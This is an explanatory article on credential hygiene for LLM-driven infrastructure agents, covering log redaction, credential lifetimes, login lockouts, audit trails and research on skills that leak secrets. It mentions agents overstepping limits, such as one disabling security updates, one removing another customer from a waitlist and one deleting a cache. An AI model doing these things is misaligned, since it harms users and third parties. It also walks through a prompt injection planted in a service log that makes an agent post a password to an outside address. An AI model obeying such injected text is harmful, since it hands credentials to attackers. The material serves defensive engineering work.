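# Operational controls for AI agents with infrastructure access: secret-free logs, credential lifetimes, login rate limits and audit trails

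## What an infrastructure agent does with a credential

An infrastructure agent is a program, driven by a large language model, that logs in to servers, databases or cloud accounts and acts on them. An operations team might use one to restart services, renew certificates or find out why a machine has run out of disk space. To log in, the agent needs credentials such as passwords, keys or tokens. Operational controls limit the harm when something goes wrong with those credentials. Most of these controls are older than language models, since administrators have long kept passwords out of logs, expired keys and counted failed logins.

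*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". The model inside such a system only produces text, and a surrounding program, the framework, carries out the actions. InfoQ (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The framework sends the model a prompt, and the model returns a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. The framework runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop ends when the model returns a final message for the user.

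The text that the model reads at each step has to fit in its context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that one call can use, including both input and output. It adds that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A working agent's window therefore fills up with command output, which sits in the same stretch of text as the engineer's instruction.

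In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions into text the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the model may follow them as though its user had given them.

A log is a program's running record of its own events, and a log platform is a central service that gathers logs from many machines so that engineers can search them. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically building and testing every change to a program before it joins the main code, so it is a natural place to catch a line that would write a password to a log.

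### Credentials and secrets

NIST's entry for *credential* lists several definitions, which mostly concern binding a person's identity to a card or token that the person controls. Operations engineers use the word more broadly, for anything that proves an identity to a system. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials found in add-on packages for agents into nine types. The ones that matter most for infrastructure work are API keys and cloud credentials, database connection strings, passwords, private keys and session tokens.

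The secret is the part of a credential that lets whoever holds it log in, such as the password for a username or the private key for a certificate. The username and certificate themselves are not secret. Cloud access keys often consist of a secret and an identifier that can safely appear in a log. A log can therefore record which credential an agent used without letting readers use it too.

### One password, 40 hosts

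Suppose a web service is leaking memory, and an engineer asks an infrastructure agent to restart it on 40 hosts and confirm that it comes back. Hosts 1 to 15 use local accounts, so each machine keeps its own separate list of users and passwords. Hosts 16 to 40 check logins against a directory, a central service such as Microsoft's Active Directory that holds accounts for the whole organisation. On those hosts the agent logs in under one shared account, svc-ops, which a nightly backup job and several engineers also use. The agent restarts the service on one host at a time, taking half a minute for each, so the job takes 20 minutes.

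The svc-ops password starts in a secret store, a service that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to programs that can prove their identity. The framework fetches the password, and at this stage the model has not seen it. Many agents don't use a secret store. Chen and colleagues explain that many frameworks run directly in the user's local environment, where add-on packages have implicit access to environment variables and to files such as the one that holds Amazon cloud keys. Such an agent has access to any credentials the user has left there, including those the task doesn't need.

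Next, the framework holds the password in memory, often as an environment variable. This is a named value that every program the framework starts can read. The framework may delete the password after a few minutes or keep it until the process ends.

At host 16 the agent presents the password for the first time. What the host receives depends on the type of credential. With a private key, the agent signs a challenge and never sends the key. A password is sent to the host over an encrypted connection, and the host checks it against the directory. The host then records the account name, time, source address and outcome in its own log.

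The login hangs at host 20. To find the cause, the model reruns the login command with the shell's trace option on. This option prints each command with its variables filled in, so the trace includes the password even though the model wrote only the variable's name.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical framework, which runs the command with the user's privileges, captures both normal output and error messages, and inserts them into the model's conversation. The password is now in the context window. If the model runs at an outside provider, the password has also left the company's network, and it is sent again with every later request because each request includes the conversation so far. With one request per host, that makes 20 more transmissions before the job ends, unless the framework trims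 the conversation.

The framework also saves a transcript of the whole session to a file. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, if a command prints a credential, the value goes into the session file, which is not encrypted at rest and is protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Claude Code keeps these files for 30 days by default so that users can resume a session, according to Anthropic. If the company running the agent also forwards transcripts to its log platform, everyone with an account there can search for the credential for as long as the platform retains the data. The security vendor GitGuardian lists other places where agents' credentials surface, including traces, tool arguments, memory stores and notebooks.

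By the end of the job, the password is in the framework's memory, the model's context, the provider's incoming requests, a transcript and a log platform. Deleting the line from the log platform removes only one copy. Changing the password makes every copy useless, but the backup job and the engineers who share svc-ops then need the new one.

### How an agent differs from a script

A script could have restarted the same service on the same hosts, and scripts can print passwords too, for example in trace mode. But a script's author fixes its commands in advance, so a reviewer can find and remove a line that would print a secret. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer has laid down, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Nobody can review an agent's commands beforehand, because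 they don't exist until the model writes them. A clean test run doesn't show that the next run will be clean either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions.

Agents differ most clearly from scripts when a login fails. A script stops or repeats the same login, while an agent reads the error and tries something else, such as another username, a key it has found in a home directory or the same command with more verbose output. People use agents for such work largely because they adapt in this way, and on a host with a stuck process this may be what the engineer wants. But the number and kind of login attempts then depend on how the model interprets the error message. The Australian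 Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to hold an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

An agent also reads text written by strangers and acts on some of it. To confirm that the web service is back, the agent on host 20 might read the service's log, which contains parts of visitors' requests. A visitor can put a sentence there that looks like a maintenance instruction. A script searching the log for the word "started" would ignore that sentence, but the model reads it in the same context window as the engineer's request and, in this case, the svc-ops password. Li and colleagues point out that once a credential has been printed into the conversation, any later prompt injection in that conversation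 can reach it. Filters on the agent's input help, but the Australian Signals Directorate considers input controls only a partial mitigation, so the controls on credentials have to be designed on the assumption that some injections will get through.

The same guidance advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A production restart under a shared account already strains that advice.

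### Four failures and the controls against them

Four things can go wrong with the credentials in the 40-host job, and they can happen separately.

| Failure | On the 40 hosts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The secret leaks | The trace at host 20 puts the svc-ops password in a transcript and on the log platform | Redaction, which removes or masks a secret before storage, and continuous-integration checks that fail when a secret reaches a log |
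| The credential outlives its task | The restart takes 20 minutes; the password still works three months later | A short time to live (TTL), the period during which a system accepts a credential, and a short cache lifetime for the agent's own copy |
| Failed logins lock an account | The agent's copy of the password is out of date and it keeps trying | A cooldown, a pause that the agent's software enforces after a failed login |
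| Nobody can tell who acted | Forty restarts, 25 of them under a name that several people and a backup job share | An audit trail that names the agent, the person who gave the task and the credential, but leaves out the secret |

The third failure is the least familiar in discussions of AI security, because it needs neither a leak nor an attacker. The split between local and directory accounts matters here. If the agent fails to log in once on every host, each of the 15 local hosts counts one failure, but the directory can count 25 failures against svc-ops, one from each directory host. If the directory locks accounts after ten failures, the agent locks svc-ops on the tenth directory host, even though its activity on any single machine looks normal, and the backup job fails that night.

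For the second failure, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Guidance on the fourth failure is less settled. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation and how to make its logs tamper-proof, but they don't yet offer an answer. Their paper grew into a NIST project, and the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as soliciting comments (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI).

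### Accident, misuse and theft

Chen and colleagues define credential leakage as exposure to any recipient or channel that a package neither declares nor needs for its stated function. The definition deliberately covers both a careless print statement and a planted credential stealer. That suits a survey of packages, but anyone choosing controls has to consider the two causes separately, because a control that works well against one may do little against the other.

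The trace at host 20 put the password in the log by accident, and nobody is trying to get it past a filter. Redaction and continuous-integration checks work best on this kind of mistake, because the same kinds recur and tools can be built to recognize them. Li and colleagues found that confirmed cases were rare among the packages they reviewed.

Misuse occurs when an agent uses a credential it legitimately holds to do something nobody approved. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a press report of an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. Keeping secrets out of logs would not have prevented this, and even perfect redaction would not stop the agent on the 40 hosts from also deleting a database cache to free memory. A short TTL prevents misuse only after the credential has expired, and an audit trail records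 misuse but does not prevent it. While the credential is valid, prevention depends on what the account has permission to do.

A thief is looking for the secret and adapts. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can steal agents' keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected, and svc-ops is both static and shared. The thief may search a log platform for passwords that leaked by accident, or trick the agent into handing one over. Every model tested in *CredLeakBench* (2026) disclosed sensitive information, in some cases to phishing messages that never asked it to log in. A short TTL is the strongest of the four controls against a stolen copy, because it takes effect even if nobody has noticed the theft. It does much less against an attacker who uses prompt injection to make the agent run the commands instead of stealing the password, because that attacker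 needs the credential only during the 20 minutes the agent is working, when it has to be valid anyway.

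## How secrets end up in an agent's logs

The password on host 20 leaked while the model was troubleshooting a hung login. Leaks into logs often begin this way because people and programs print more than usual while diagnosing a fault. A secret can also reach a log through a forgotten debug line, an error message, a list of running processes, a shell's history file or the agent's transcript.

### Debug lines, whole objects and error messages

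The simplest case is a line of code that a developer added while testing and forgot to remove. In an April 2026 survey of skills (add-on packages that teach an agent a particular job), Chen and colleagues found one for Google Workspace that prints an access token and a refresh token to the console. The access token lets its holder use the account for a limited time. The refresh token is usually worth more to a thief because it can be used to obtain new access tokens. The line did little harm while the developer was testing, because nobody else was looking at the screen.

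A developer can also leak a secret without naming it in the code. Requests to web services usually carry the credential in a header, so a developer who logs a whole request to see why the server rejected it logs the credential too. One web-scraping skill in the survey attaches a session cookie to every request by default. Any line that printed one of those requests would print the cookie, and a reviewer searching the code for words like "password" would miss that line. Some skills also print their configuration for diagnosis, including environment variables, where many programs keep their keys.

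Third-party libraries can expose secrets through their error messages. A database connection string, for example, often holds the username, password and host in a single address. If the database is down and the driver includes that address in its error, the password ends up in the log. Tokens in web address parameters can leak the same way. A test in which every connection succeeds won't reveal the problem. Teams can't simply turn off error messages, because the agent uses them to decide what to do next.

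### Command lines and shell history

On many Unix-like systems, any user can list the running processes with their full command lines, so a password passed as an argument is visible to every other account while the command runs. Chen and colleagues counted 110 issues in 77 skills where the developer had put a credential in a command-line argument, a process parameter or a web address.

Official instructions sometimes tell users to pass an API key as an argument or save it in a configuration file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) criticises popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, for doing this. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them.

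*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes how such an argument reaches a model. A debugging command unrelated to credentials used `ps`, which lists processes, to look at a running experiment. The experiment's command line contained an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback in case the environment variable was empty. The key went into the agent's transcript with the rest of the listing and stayed there through later turns. An agent investigating a memory leak on 40 hosts would have good reason to run `ps` on all of them.

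An interactive shell also saves the user's commands to a history file, so a password typed as an argument stays there after the command finishes. Agents often run single commands in a shell without a terminal, which normally writes no history. An agent may still read a person's history file, perhaps to find out how the team usually logs in to a host, and bring old passwords into its context.

Chen and colleagues found only five issues involving shell history, temporary files and similar leftovers. One was a skill that wrote a private signing key to a directory every user on the machine could read. But they tested each skill in a fresh container, so there was no old history to find. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines in daily use that attackers had compromised through malicious JavaScript packages in late 2025, in the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign. Each secret that still worked appeared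 in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. About 59% of the machines were build servers, which resemble an infrastructure agent's environment more than laptops do.

### Saved transcripts

When an agent runs the commands, secrets can reach its transcript by any of these routes. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) searched 45 saved sessions from one developer's work with the Copilot agent in VS Code. It found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records, spread over 16 sessions. Many of these matched loose patterns such as password assignments, but 208 were high-confidence matches for tokens. Those 208 matches came from five different tokens, each appearing about 42 times on average.

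The model wrote most of the copies. Of the 1,326 records, 654 were the agent's messages, 628 were arguments it had passed to tools, and 44 were prompts in which the developer had supplied the string. A filter on command output alone would have missed all of them. The sessions come from one person using one product, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere, but the repetition follows from how agents work, since a model that has read a token may write it again whenever a command needs it.

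Transcripts can also reach readers well outside the team, which users may not expect. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 sessions from 1,441 GitHub repositories. SpecStory, a tool that exports an agent's chat history as text files, had saved them in a folder inside each project. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent on public repositories, including prompts, intermediate reasoning and tool calls. Collecting them did not require developers to opt in. *SWE-chat* (2026) used only sessions that developers had chosen to publish, and its logs include the shell commands. The session counts don't show how many transcripts contained secrets.

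*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-written software, points out that repository scanners examine stored files, but an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that isn't saved in a form they can read. The model's provider may still have received the secret.

### Why printed output matters more for an agent

An outsider must get into a server to read its log files. Li and colleagues note that printed output is easier to reach because it is already in the model's context, and an outsider can request it with an injected instruction.

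Suppose a visitor plants such an instruction in the web service's log, telling maintenance agents to post their recent login output to an outside address. The agent reads it at host 27, after the leak at host 20. If the model follows the instruction, it copies the svc-ops password into the post. The visitor needs no account on any of the hosts, only a way to get a sentence into a log that the agent will read after the leak.

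For this to work, the agent must also be able to send text somewhere the attacker can see, such as a web request, an email or a public ticket. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who asks the agent to show the tokens in its output. That scenario applies more to an agent that strangers can chat with than to one that takes instructions only from engineers.

Printing a secret adds little risk if the agent already has a shell and the password in its environment, because an injected instruction could tell it to read the environment variable. In other cases, printing exposes a secret the agent could not otherwise get. A rule may block commands for reading credentials, the framework may have since deleted its own copy, or the secret may belong to a different program, as the key in the `ps` listing did. Once the secret is in the conversation, the model can repeat it without fetching it again.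 Chen and colleagues therefore want frameworks to remove recognisable credentials from output before the model reads it.

### How many skills print credentials

Two research teams have measured this in public registries of skills, and their results are far apart.

Chen and colleagues took a random 10% sample (17,022 skills) from the SkillsMP registry. They narrowed it to 3,156 candidates by searching for credential-related words and checking whether the code passed a credential to a print statement, a file or the network. They then ran each candidate with a Claude Code agent in an isolated sandbox, using mock credentials that contained a marker unique to that skill, so they could trace any leak in the output to its source. Each candidate had three ordinary runs and three in which the content it processed contained an attacker's instruction to reveal the key. Three of the researchers then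 reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

They confirmed 520 affected skills with 1,708 separate issues. Malicious skills made up 83 of the 520 and accounted for 337 issues. The other 437 had careless developers and accounted for 1,371 issues. Of those 1,371, 1,007 (73.5%), from 352 skills, fell into a category made up mainly of console logs and debug output. The much-quoted 73.5% is thus a share of the issues caused by negligence, and the same 1,007 issues are 59% of the full 1,708.

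Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, examined all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub. They used taint analysis, which traces through source code whether data from marked sources (here, environment variables and credential files) can reach marked destinations (here, print statements and log calls). The analysis flagged 2,511 skills, of which 433 had some sign of a credential in the lines around the print statement. One researcher read all 433 and confirmed that 22 printed a real secret. A second researcher independently labelled a random 150 of the 433 and agreed on every one. The other 411 printed things like host names, file paths, masked previews or the name of a credential without its value, so running such an analysis on every build could produce many false alarms.

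Another 2,075 flagged skills had no sign of a credential near the print statement. Li and colleagues checked 100 of these at random and found six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it, so checking more lines around the print statement would not have helped.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
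|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP, February 2026 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Skills covered | 17,022 (random sample) | 48,682 (all) |
| Method | Static filter, sandbox runs, manual review | Taint analysis, manual review |
| Skills that leak through output | 352 | 22 confirmed, about 147 with the estimate |
| Share of skills | 2.1% | 0.05% confirmed, 0.3% with the estimate |

The first rate is about seven times the second, a difference that chance in the sample of 100 can't explain. The 95% confidence interval for the six leaks runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, which puts the ClawHub rate between 0.2% and 0.6%.

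### Why the two rates differ

Differences between the registries may explain some of the gap. Only 44% of the skills on ClawHub contain any code, and a skill with only written instructions has no print statement. Among the 21,580 skills with code, the estimated rate is 0.7%. Even if every skill in the SkillsMP sample contained code, which is unlikely, the rate there would still be three times as high. Skill developers on one registry may also be more careful than those on the other, but neither research team tried its method on the other's registry. The snapshots are only a month apart, so timing probably matters little.

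Li and colleagues point to the difference in method, because running a skill can reveal secrets that appear only at run time. For example, their taint analysis would not follow a token that a server issues at sign-in, because the token comes from neither an environment variable nor a credential file. But the sandbox runs could only test skills that had passed a static filter, which was in some ways cruder than the taint analysis. For instance, the filter did not follow a secret copied from one variable to another. The runs gave better evidence about the skills they tested but could not recover those the filter had discarded, so the sandbox count misses some leaks too.

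The definition of a leak probably matters most. Li and colleagues counted a skill only if its code printed a real secret value. Chen and colleagues also counted skills that leaked a credential under attack. They required a leak in at least two of three ordinary runs, but in only one of three attacked runs. Of their 437 careless skills, 200 leaked consistently in ordinary use and 237 qualified because of the attacked runs. So at most 200 of the 352 skills could have leaked consistently without an attacker, which would bring the SkillsMP rate down to 1.2% or less. Their paper elsewhere describes 466 of the 520 affected skills as leaking during normal execution. That is hard to reconcile with its classification, in which 283 skills, including the malicious ones, leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs.

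Some of the leaks under attack may also have been due more to the agent than to the skill. The agent could read the places where the mock keys were stored, so if it obeyed the injected text, it might have printed them whatever the skill's code did. Li and colleagues observed something similar in a separate experiment on code execution. An agent ran the attacker's command for 97 of 200 sampled skills, but in 95 of those cases the agent had put the command in its own command line, and its shell ran the command before the skill started.

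The lower rate better estimates how often a skill prints a secret because its author was careless, while the higher rate is closer to how often an agent using the skill can be made to reveal one. If an agent has 20 skills drawn at random, the chance that at least one leaks is about 6% at the lower rate and 34% at the higher. Both figures are rough for infrastructure work, because a team may write its own scripts and the largest named group of affected skills on SkillsMP was for web scraping.

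### Secrets in the code that agents write

Coding agents can also put secrets into the programs they help write. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) made on public GitHub in 2025. It reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

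GitGuardian's monthly figures are less alarming. The rate for commits made with Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian links the fall to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new model released in late September, although it also says the decline began after August. The yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the peak month's 31 per 1,000, or 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently.

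The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the additional leaks. From April, its commits averaged about twice the length of those by people alone, so the rate of leaks per line may have been similar. People who use a coding agent may also be newer to programming, or may build more projects that need API keys. GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as simply a failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish. The 3.2% figure covers only Claude Code, although the headline of SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* extends the finding to assistants in general.

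A figure from the SkillsMP survey has a similar weakness. In 72% of the cases where a developer had written a credential directly into a skill, Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages. They suggest that coding assistants may be spreading the habit. But people who write skills for agents presumably use AI assistance a great deal anyway, and we can't tell whether it makes the mistake more likely without knowing how often the same signs appear for skills that contain no credentials.

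## Removing secrets before a log line is written

Programmers keep secrets out of logs mainly by logging only approved fields, wrapping secrets in a type that prints as a mask, replacing exact matches of known secrets, or masking any text that looks like a credential. In *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, Reyes (2024) covers these and several other measures and argues that no single one fixes even 80% of the problem.

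### An approved list of fields

This method records only the listed fields of a structured event (a set of named fields). For a restart on host 20, the list might allow the time, host, account, action, exit code and duration. If a developer passes a whole web request to the logger, the record omits the session cookie and everything else not on the list. Reyes recommends sending all events through a single logging path, because the list can't filter events that bypass that path. Error-monitoring services often bypass it, and they may record a program's local variables when it fails, including one that holds the database password.

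*Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (Aghili, Li and Khomh, 2025) examined 25 public log datasets, which give an idea of what a list has to handle. All of them had timestamps, 80% had IP addresses, 72% had file paths and 24% had URLs. A URL can carry a token, which the list would miss because it checks a field's name but not its contents. Usernames can also expose secrets, because people type passwords into the username box by mistake. According to Reyes, this is why Amazon's login alerts sometimes show a placeholder in place of the username.

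The list works well for the framework's own events but helps little with the agent's transcript, which is mostly free text. A team that drops the free text also loses the explanation of why the login hung.

### A type that prints as a mask

A framework can also wrap the password in an object as soon as it arrives from the secret store. Printing the object gives "[redacted]". Code that needs the real value has to call a function that Reyes names `unwrap`, so a reviewer can search for every call. In some languages, the compiler can reject a program that passes the wrapped value to the logger.

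Whether the mask appears depends on how the logger turns objects into text. Reyes's TypeScript version with `unwrap` overrides the method that converts an object to a string. A JSON logger copies an ordinary object's fields, including the password, without calling that method, so the class needs a second override for JSON.

Reyes also describes a read-once object, which raises an error if anything unwraps it a second time. This catches a forgotten debug line that runs after the login. In the 40-host job, though, a single read-once object would work on host 16 and fail on host 17, so the framework would have to fetch the password again for each host.

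A wrapper works only inside the program that created it. To log in, the framework unwraps the password and passes it to another program, often through an environment variable. The shell that printed the trace at host 20 had received the password as an ordinary string, so the trace included it.

### Replacing known values exactly

Exact replacement could have caught the secret in that trace. The framework keeps a list of the secrets it has fetched, searches all text for them and masks any it finds. It rarely masks the wrong text, because a long random password almost never appears in a log by chance. But it can't mask a secret that isn't on the list, such as the other program's key in the `ps` listing, and it misses a listed secret whose characters have been changed.

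Suppose the svc-ops password is `Fjord"7/mast`. It could appear in command output in at least five forms.

| Form | Text in the output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | `Fjord"7/mast` | Found |
| URL-encoded | `Fjord%227%2Fmast` | Missed |
| JSON-escaped | `Fjord\"7/mast` | Missed |
| `svc-ops:` plus the password, in Base64 | `c3ZjLW9wczpGam9yZCI3L21hc3Q=` | Missed |
| Split across two chunks | `Fjord"`, then `7/mast` | Missed |

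URL encoding and JSON escaping change particular characters in a fixed way, so the framework can compute both forms of each secret in advance and add them to its list.

Base64 is harder to filter. It turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols, encoding three bytes at a time, so a password's encoded form depends on what comes before it. Web clients use Base64 to send a username and password together in a login header. On its own, the password becomes `RmpvcmQiNy9tYXN0`, but that string doesn't occur in the table's Base64 entry because the eight bytes of `svc-ops:` shift the grouping. A filter therefore needs a separate form for each of the three possible positions. *Class Base64SecretPatternFactory*, from the continuous-integration server Jenkins, documents a function that returns a collection of Base64 forms for one secret. *keyhog-scanner 0.2.1*, a secret-detection library, instead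 decodes any Base64 it finds and scans the result.

Base64 is common in infrastructure work. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs*, documentation for a commercial product built on Jenkins, gives an example with Kubernetes, which runs containers. The product masks temporary Amazon credentials when a command stores them in Kubernetes, but if a later command reads them back, Kubernetes returns them in Base64 and they appear in the log unmasked.

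The split password has a different cause. A framework receives a running command's output in chunks, and a filter that checks each chunk separately misses a password split between two of them. The filter can instead hold back the end of a chunk when it matches the beginning of a listed secret. Here it would hold `Fjord"` until the next chunk arrived. If the command hangs at that point, the filter can mask the held text, which at worst hides a few harmless characters.

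### How GitHub Actions masks secrets

GitHub Actions, GitHub's continuous-integration service, relies on exact replacement. A team stores a secret in its settings, and a workflow (the file that defines the automated jobs) requests it by name. The runner, the machine that runs the job, then masks the value in the log. According to an older version of GitHub's hardening guide, the runner looks for exact matches and common encodings such as Base64. GitHub's *Secrets* warns that redaction is not guaranteed because a value can be transformed in many ways.

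A common mistake is to store several values as one secret, such as JSON with both the username and the password. The runner then looks for the whole JSON text. If a step extracts the password with `fromJSON` and prints it, the password doesn't match that text, so it isn't redacted. Datadog's *Unredacted secrets* describes a rule that flags workflows for doing this, and GitHub recommends creating a separate secret for each value.

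Some secrets, such as the temporary token a workflow receives when it logs in to a cloud account, don't exist until the job is running, so nobody can put them in the settings beforehand. The workflow can register such a secret with the `add-mask` command, but this masks only the lines written afterwards (Powell, 2022, *Working with add-mask and GitHub Actions*). A login tool that prints its new token therefore leaks it before the workflow can register it. The runner also redacts only secrets that the current job uses, so if a job prints another job's password from a shared file, the password appears in full.

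In Debian's copy of GitLab's *maskable.rb*, a value can be masked only if it fits on one line, contains no spaces and has at least eight characters. A private key in its usual multi-line format therefore can't be masked. According to *Prevent credential leakage by reducing masked variables restrictions*, a GitLab request to relax these rules, they also exclude service-account credentials, which usually come as JSON.

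### Matching the shape of a secret

Pattern matching needs no list of secrets. *Redacting the secret you didn't know was in the string*, a blog post about a Go library, opens with a case where an outside service included the program's own token in an error message. The library searches text for known secret formats and masks any matches. One pattern looks for `ghp_` followed by at least 30 letters or digits, the format of a GitHub access token. Others look for the prefixes that OpenAI, Slack and Google put on their keys, for passwords inside URLs of the form `https://user:pass@host`, and for authorization headers. These patterns would have caught the key in the `ps` listing if it had a recognisable prefix. The svc-ops password has none, so they would miss it unless it appeared in a URL or a header.

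Patterns can also mask the wrong half of a credential. The library masks Amazon access key IDs, which begin with `AKIA`, although they aren't secret and an investigator would want to see them. It misses the matching secret key, which has no prefix and is 40 characters long, because its fallback rule masks only unbroken runs of 41 or more letters and digits. The minimum is 41 so that the rule doesn't mask commit hashes, which are also 40 characters long. CloudBees has a pattern for Amazon's secret keys, but warns that it can match other strings of mixed-case letters and digits.

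For secrets with no prefix, some scanners measure how random a string looks. They use Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the i-th distinct character. The result is in bits per character, and it rises as the characters become more varied.

Take the random token `t4Xq9LmZ4wBe7XrKq2Vd`. Of its 20 characters, 14 appear once and three appear twice, so

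H = 14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 3 × (2/20) × log₂ 10 = 3.025 + 0.997 = 4.02.

The commit hash `e83c5163316f89bfbde7d9ab23ca2e25604af290` is a harmless identifier for one version of a program. Two of its digits appear four times, six appear three times, six appear twice and two appear once, so the same formula gives 3.91.

A threshold of 4.0 would narrowly separate these two. With two more repeated pairs, the token would score 3.82, below the hash. The svc-ops password scores only 3.58, the maximum for 12 characters, because all of its characters are different. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag this commit hash and most others. A threshold above 4.0 would never flag a commit hash, because a string drawn from the 16 hexadecimal digits can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4, but it would also miss every key written in hexadecimal. Entropy can't distinguish a 40-digit hexadecimal key from a commit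 hash, since both are random strings of the same digits. Telling them apart requires the surrounding text, such as the word "commit" or "key" before the string.

### What researchers have measured

Learned detectors use that surrounding text. The most detailed test on real logs is *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which labelled 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. It compared hand-written patterns with its own language model, also called SDLog, trained to label each word in a log line. It measured both on precision (the share of flagged items that are correct), recall (the share of real items found) and F1, which combines the two.

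The hand-written patterns were less dependable than they looked. Aghili and colleagues collected 41 from research papers and three companies. The 17 patterns for IP addresses had F1 scores from 0% to 88.5%. The only pattern for MAC addresses, which identify network cards, found none because it required the address to be the whole line. Dropping that requirement raised its score to 99.4%. Scores also depended on the order in which the patterns ran. When the researchers ran the best pattern for each of eight categories in 500 random orders, the score for URLs ranged from 16.6% to 95.1%, because another pattern could replace part of a URL first.

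SDLog did better than patterns overall, even on systems it had not seen in training. It improved further with 100 labelled lines from the target system, which the paper estimates take two to three days to prepare. But those lines may have made the test easier. The Apache sample has 2,000 lines but only six distinct message templates, so 100 lines can cover much of what appears in the rest. Without the extra lines, SDLog found none of the 128 URLs and scored 57.1% on MAC addresses, two exceptions to the paper's claim that it beats patterns in every category.

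The labels cover items such as addresses, file paths, usernames and identifiers, but not credentials. Aghili and colleagues acknowledge that SDLog may be less effective on API keys. Their scores measure how well a learned detector works on an unfamiliar log format, but not how many passwords it would catch.

Newer work does test credential detection, though not in logs. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that was tested on source code. It runs on a laptop, so a team can use it without sending unredacted logs to an outside service. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners on web applications with 194 known credentials, and SecretSifter had the best F1 score.

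| Detector | Tested on | Looking for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDLog, unfamiliar system | Real logs | Addresses, paths, names, identifiers | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| SDLog, after 100 lines from that system | Real logs | The same | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Source code | Credentials | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| SecretSifter | Web applications | Credentials | 86.3% | 77.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the texts and targets differ. The figures for Privacy Filter are also based on fragments of text, so they don't show how often it masked a whole secret. When de Bourcy and colleagues required the exact beginning and end of each secret, F1 fell from 84.2% to 61.7%. They attribute the drop to secrets that the filter found only in part. Masking part of a secret leaves the rest in the log.

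In a separate test on artificial sentences, Privacy Filter found 71% of secrets when a clue such as "my password is" came first, but only 36% when the secret stood alone. Agents often output secrets without such a clue, for instance when they print a file that contains only a token.

Balanced test sets can also make a detector look more precise than it would be on a log. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 98.5% on 3,000 candidate strings, half of them real secrets. A working log might have 999 harmless candidates for every real secret. If the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 15 false alarms for each secret it finds, and its precision falls to 6%.

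The more often a secret is repeated, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one copy. In the saved sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, each token appeared about 42 times on average. If a detector catches 96.5% of copies and its misses are independent, at least one of 42 copies gets through 78% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, since copies in similar surroundings tend to be caught or missed together. A framework can reduce this risk by adding every value the detector finds to its exact-replacement list, so that one detection is enough to mask all the plain copies.

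### Where an agent needs the filter

Ordinary programs need to redact secrets only before writing text to a log. An agent's framework also has to redact them from command output before the model reads it. Otherwise, the trace at host 20 would still put the svc-ops password in the model's context, even if the password were redacted from the log.

The first filter therefore belongs between the command and the prompt. It has to cover both normal and error output, because the shell writes its trace to the error stream. A second filter belongs wherever the framework saves anything, including the transcript, debug files and text bound for the log platform. It catches secrets that didn't come from a command, such as a password an engineer pasted into the request. Build tests can check both filters with a fake password.

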